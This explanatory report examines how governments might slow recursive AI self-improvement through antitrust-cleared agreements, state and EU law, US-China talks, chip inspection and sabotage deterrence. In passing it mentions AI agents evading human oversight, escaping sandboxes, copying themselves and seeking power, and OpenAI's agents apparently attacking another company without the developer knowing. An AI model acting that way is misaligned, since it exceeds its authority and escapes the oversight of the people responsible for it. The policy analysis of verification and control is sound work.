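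Competition law makes a firmer agreement risky. The Sherman Act, the main American competition law, prohibits agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. The law firm Holland & Knight warns in *AI Pacing Agreements* that a coordinated slowdown could count as competitors restricting output or slowing innovation, and that existing protections for joint research cover it only partly. A safety motive may not make such an agreement legal. In 1978 the Supreme Court rejected an engineering society's ban on competitive bidding, which the society had defended by arguing that price competition would lead to dangerous work. AI companies would be making a similar argument if they told a court that competition makes AI dangerous.

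Lawyers disagree about how serious the legal risk is. Loupia (2026), in *Les géants de l'IA veulent ralentir*, recalls the European Commission's 2021 decision to fine Volkswagen and BMW €875 million for agreeing not to compete on cleaning diesel exhaust better than the law required. The precedent isn't exact, because that agreement made cars dirtier, whereas a slowdown is supposed to make AI safer. But AI companies have already been sued. Scripps News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026), published nine days after Amodei's first essay on pacing, reports the plaintiffs' claims that the companies coordinated to slow development and that this could harm paying subscribers.

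*Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* (Koenig, 2026) reports that the companies have asked Congress and regulators for a broad antitrust exemption that would let them slow down together. FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson, who called the request "moat-digging", suspects that they want protection from new competitors. Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* quotes Jonathan Kanter, a former head of antitrust enforcement at the Justice Department, as saying that legitimate safety work needs no exemption.

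Kanter is probably right about sharing a method for catching agents that escape a sandbox. Under official guidance from 2014, competitors may share technical information about cyber threats. An agreement that nobody will train a stronger model before March is much harder to fit under that guidance. Companies could use a service the Justice Department relaunched in July to ask in advance whether it would challenge such an agreement. But Lent and Schwartz (2026), in *DOJ Revives Business Review Letters, Then Withdraws One*, note that a month later the department withdrew an assurance it had given in 1987, and its assurances don't prevent private lawsuits.

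None of this stops a company from pausing alone. American companies may also lobby together for a law that would slow all of them, since the courts protect joint appeals to government. Such a law would be better than an exemption, which would let willing companies agree but would not bind any that refused. The willing companies could also use their meetings to protect their own position.

### Laws that apply before a model's release

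California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, is the most relevant American state law because it covers AI used inside a company. A large developer must publish how it manages catastrophic risks, including the risk that a model it uses internally will evade human oversight. It must also send summaries of its assessments of internal use to the state and report serious incidents within 15 days, and it may not punish staff who disclose certain dangers. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, has similar requirements and a 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents.

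California's SB 53 makes it illegal for a large developer to break its own published safety framework, which gives voluntary promises some legal force. But the developer can rewrite the framework if it publishes and explains the change. The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, an amount Anthropic took in about every eight minutes in the third quarter of 2026. The law lets the state learn a good deal about RSI but gives it no power to limit how fast RSI proceeds.

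The European Union can impose much larger fines, of up to 3% of a company's worldwide turnover. Its AI Act presumes that any general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ computing operations poses a systemic risk. The developer must assess and reduce that risk, protect the model against theft and report serious incidents. However, the Act mainly covers models that companies put on the European market, and it exempts research and development before that point. A developer that used an unreleased model only to build its successor could argue that the rules did not apply yet. Regulators might then not learn how the successor was built until the company released it.

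Amodei's November proposal would close this gap in the United States by letting regulators block a model's training or internal use. According to Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*, he argues that a single company breaking the rules could endanger the public, so compliance should be compulsory, as it is in aviation and medicine. Compulsory compliance would address the main weakness of the White House accord.

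Common Dreams reports that Casar responded with the ban he and Sanders had already proposed, not with a bill based on Amodei's five principles. Any bill that Congress doesn't pass by 3 January will have to be reintroduced in the next Congress. Trump could also veto a bill that passes. He told Asia-Pacific leaders in November that the United States would not allow anything to "control or stifle" the technology, according to The Daily Jagran's *Trump Claims US Leads In 'Superintelligence', Xi Advocates 'AI For All'* (2026).

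### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

An American law would not bind developers in China. In September, the United States announced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" with China that would meet by November, as Berkowitz reported in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said on 10 November that he expected the two countries to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release. He also cautioned that they should "harbor no illusions" about their differences, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

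Trump and Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed people should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). This goes further than Xi's 2024 agreement with President Joe Biden, which covered only the decision to use nuclear weapons. The leaders discussed AI by the deadline, but news accounts don't describe technical officials comparing tests, so it is unclear whether the dialogue itself has properly begun.

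The agreement doesn't cover RSI, since a company could keep people in charge of every weapon and still let an AI design its successor. The planned channel for urgent AI incidents is more relevant, although Veja's *O pedido de Xi Jinping aos EUA* reported on the day of the meeting that the two countries still had to settle the details. Its usefulness would depend on how quickly companies notice incidents. If OpenAI's agents had attacked a Chinese company in July, there would have been nothing to report through the channel for about a week, because OpenAI did not know that its agents were responsible.

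Chinese officials talk more about human control in general than about RSI. Xi told Trump that the two countries should ensure that AI "remains under human control", according to the state news agency Xinhua, quoted in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026). In 2024 a Chinese standards committee published a safety framework that warned of AI systems copying themselves and seeking power. Chinese scientists such as Andrew Yao signed the Beijing statement against AI that improves itself without human approval. These statements show that concern about losing control of AI is not only American, but they don't commit any Chinese developer to a limit.

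China's support for open models would also complicate an agreement. In July, Xi urged other countries to use open-source AI. Anyone with enough chips can use an open model for research, so a limit that binds only frontier companies would not cover many possible users.

The dispute over chips is another obstacle. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* describes new friction over American export restrictions. China would be reluctant to disclose the location of all its chips to a country that is trying to limit its supply. But the two leaders expect to meet again in December, at the G20 summit in Miami.

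### What inspectors could see

Trust would matter less if each country could check what the other was doing. Physical equipment is easier to check than the research itself. Training a frontier model takes many thousands of specialised chips, and only a few companies can make the best ones. A large data centre also needs a lot of electricity and cooling, so satellites and power records can reveal it.

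| Activity | Visible from outside? | Visible to inspectors on site? |
|---|---|---|
| Building a very large data centre | Yes | Yes |
| A large training run | Partly, through power use | Yes, with records from the chips |
| AI agents doing AI research | No, it resembles serving customers | Only with access to the agents' work |
| Small experiments | No | Only at declared sites |
| Discovering a better algorithm | No | Mainly through staff and research records |

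An inspection system could start by registering advanced chips at the factory and tracking them to declared data centres. Inspectors would then visit, count the chips and look for undeclared equipment. But a count would not show whether the chips were being used to answer customers' questions or to train a new model, so inspectors would also need to check the computations themselves.

Yonadav Shavit proposed a way to check whether developers are keeping to limits on AI training in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023). Chips would occasionally save a snapshot of the model weights in use, which the chips' owner could not alter. The developer would keep records of its training runs. An inspector could later rerun short stretches of a run and check that the results matched the records and the snapshots. A snapshot that matched no declared run would suggest secret training.

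Verification would work better for large training runs than for full recursive self-improvement (RSI). Agents that design a successor mostly read, write code and run small experiments, which can look like ordinary software work for a customer. Inspectors would need records of what the agents were working on, and those records contain a company's most valuable secrets. In *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025), Mauricio Baker and colleagues at RAND therefore combined technical checks with interviews and protection for whistleblowers. They described six largely independent layers, so that anyone cheating would have to defeat several at once. They also warned that nobody had yet built or thoroughly tested most of the technology.

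Diario TI reports that Amodei prefers capability thresholds to caps on computing power. Capability is the better measure of danger, but a foreign inspector can count chips much more easily than test a secret model. An international agreement might therefore have to limit computing power even if domestic laws limit capability.

### What a hidden project could still do

If a government hid 10,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, released in 2022, they would use about 14 megawatts with cooling, roughly as much electricity as 12,000 American homes. The government could disguise the facility as an ordinary industrial site. At 40% of their top speed, the chips could repeat the original GPT-4's training run in about two months, based on Epoch AI's estimate of the run's size.

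A new model only as capable as GPT-4 would be no threat today, but better algorithms would let the same chips do more every year. Suppose an agreement freezes the strongest permitted models at their current level, and a hidden project has 1% of the computing power needed to build one. If its algorithms became three times as efficient each year, the recent rate in Cunningham and colleagues' calculation, the project would catch up in about 4.2 years. If their efficiency tripled only every two years, it would take about 8.4 years.

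The slower figure may be more accurate for a hidden project, which would lack the industry-wide research and enormous experiments that produced the recent rate. But some important discoveries need very little equipment. Google researchers trained the largest version of the original transformer on eight chips in three and a half days.

Even a four-year delay would be enough for the extra year or two of safety work that Amodei wants. So inspectors don't need to find every chip, as long as they keep secret projects small enough to be slow. But a stolen frontier model would remove most of the delay, so an agreement would also have to protect model weights.

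Inspectors could also look for smaller projects. In 2025, researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which Yudkowsky founded, proposed an agreement under which countries would monitor any cluster more powerful than 16 H100 chips and restrict some research on algorithms. This would make a project much harder to hide. But governments would also have to supervise universities and small companies, and police research as well as hardware. Few countries would accept that unless they were already convinced the danger was extreme.

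### A treaty that held and one that did not

In 1963 the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union agreed to stop testing nuclear weapons in the atmosphere, in space and under water. They largely kept the agreement, partly because each could detect such tests from far away. They could not agree to ban underground tests, which are easy to confuse with small earthquakes. The Americans wanted at least seven inspections a year on Soviet territory, and the Soviets offered no more than three.

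The 1963 test ban worked because the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union banned only the nuclear tests they could detect. But testing continued underground, and both superpowers carried out more tests after the treaty than before it. If governments capped only large training runs, developers would have a similar reason to shift their effort to algorithms and small experiments. Progress would probably slow, but it would not stop.

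The Soviet Union secretly broke the 1972 ban on biological weapons. The ban covered work that a country can hide in an ordinary-looking laboratory, and it included no routine inspections. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a Soviet military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. The Soviet authorities blamed contaminated meat, and Russia did not admit the truth until 1992. Outsiders had suspected a breach for more than a decade but had no agreed way to investigate it.

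An AI agreement would be easier to check than the ban on biological weapons because AI chips are far harder to make than anthrax. But RSI could be harder to detect than a nuclear test, which is a single event, because it could develop gradually in the same data centres that serve ordinary customers. Cheating could also bring a much larger advantage. The Soviet Union's secret biological weapons programme did not give it power over the United States, which could still retaliate with nuclear weapons. Secret RSI might give the cheater a permanent lead, so rivals would need to discover the breach within months.

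### Threatening to disable a rival's project

Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang suggest a way to restrain rivals without their consent. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), they argue that a great power would sabotage any AI project that threatened to give a rival control of the world. It would do so by spying on the project, corrupting its training runs through cyberattacks or, as a last resort, bombing its data centres. If every state expects this, none has much reason to seek such control. Hendrycks and his co-authors call this "mutual assured AI malfunction", after the Cold War doctrine of mutual assured destruction, and think it already describes the position of the leading AI powers.

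"Superintelligence Strategy" (2025) argues that states can deter rivals' dangerous AI projects by threatening to sabotage them. It treats fully autonomous AI research as a particularly dangerous step, so full RSI is the kind of project this threat should deter. The paper also recommends building data centres away from cities and making clear in advance which actions would provoke which response. If the paper is right, no country can realistically hope to reach RSI first and keep a decisive lead, because the country closest to RSI would also be the most likely target.

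The threat to attack a rival's dangerous AI project works only if states can detect such projects. Jason Ross Arnold argued in *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) that this is harder than proponents of this threat assume. A state might miss a dangerous project, or attack a harmless one because it misread the signs. The gradual move from AI-assisted research to full recursive self-improvement makes this worse, since there may be no obvious moment to act.

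If a rival has a 60% chance of detecting a project and a 70% chance of disabling it once detected, the project has a 42% chance of failing and a 58% chance of succeeding. A government that cared only about the expected result would go ahead unless the loss from failure was at least about 1.4 times the gain from success. A state that believed recursive self-improvement would bring lasting supremacy might accept those odds, although the rival could lower them with better intelligence about the project.

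Sabotage may also fail to end a project. The Stuxnet computer worm destroyed about a thousand of Iran's uranium centrifuges around 2010, but Iran replaced them and continued. A developer could likewise store copies of its weights in several places and resume work after an attack. Hendrycks and his co-authors could reply that repeated delays are enough if the alternative is losing everything. That is reasonable for cyberattacks, but bombing a nuclear power's data centres could start the catastrophe that the threat of sabotage is meant to prevent.

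In the Cold War, each superpower threatened to retaliate after an attack. A state that threatens to attack a rival's AI project would have to strike before the project was finished, based on a guess about what the rival was about to achieve. That gives both sides a reason to hurry and to hide their work, which makes inspection harder. The threat also does nothing about the race between companies in one country, such as Anthropic and OpenAI, because the United States would not attack one to reassure the other.
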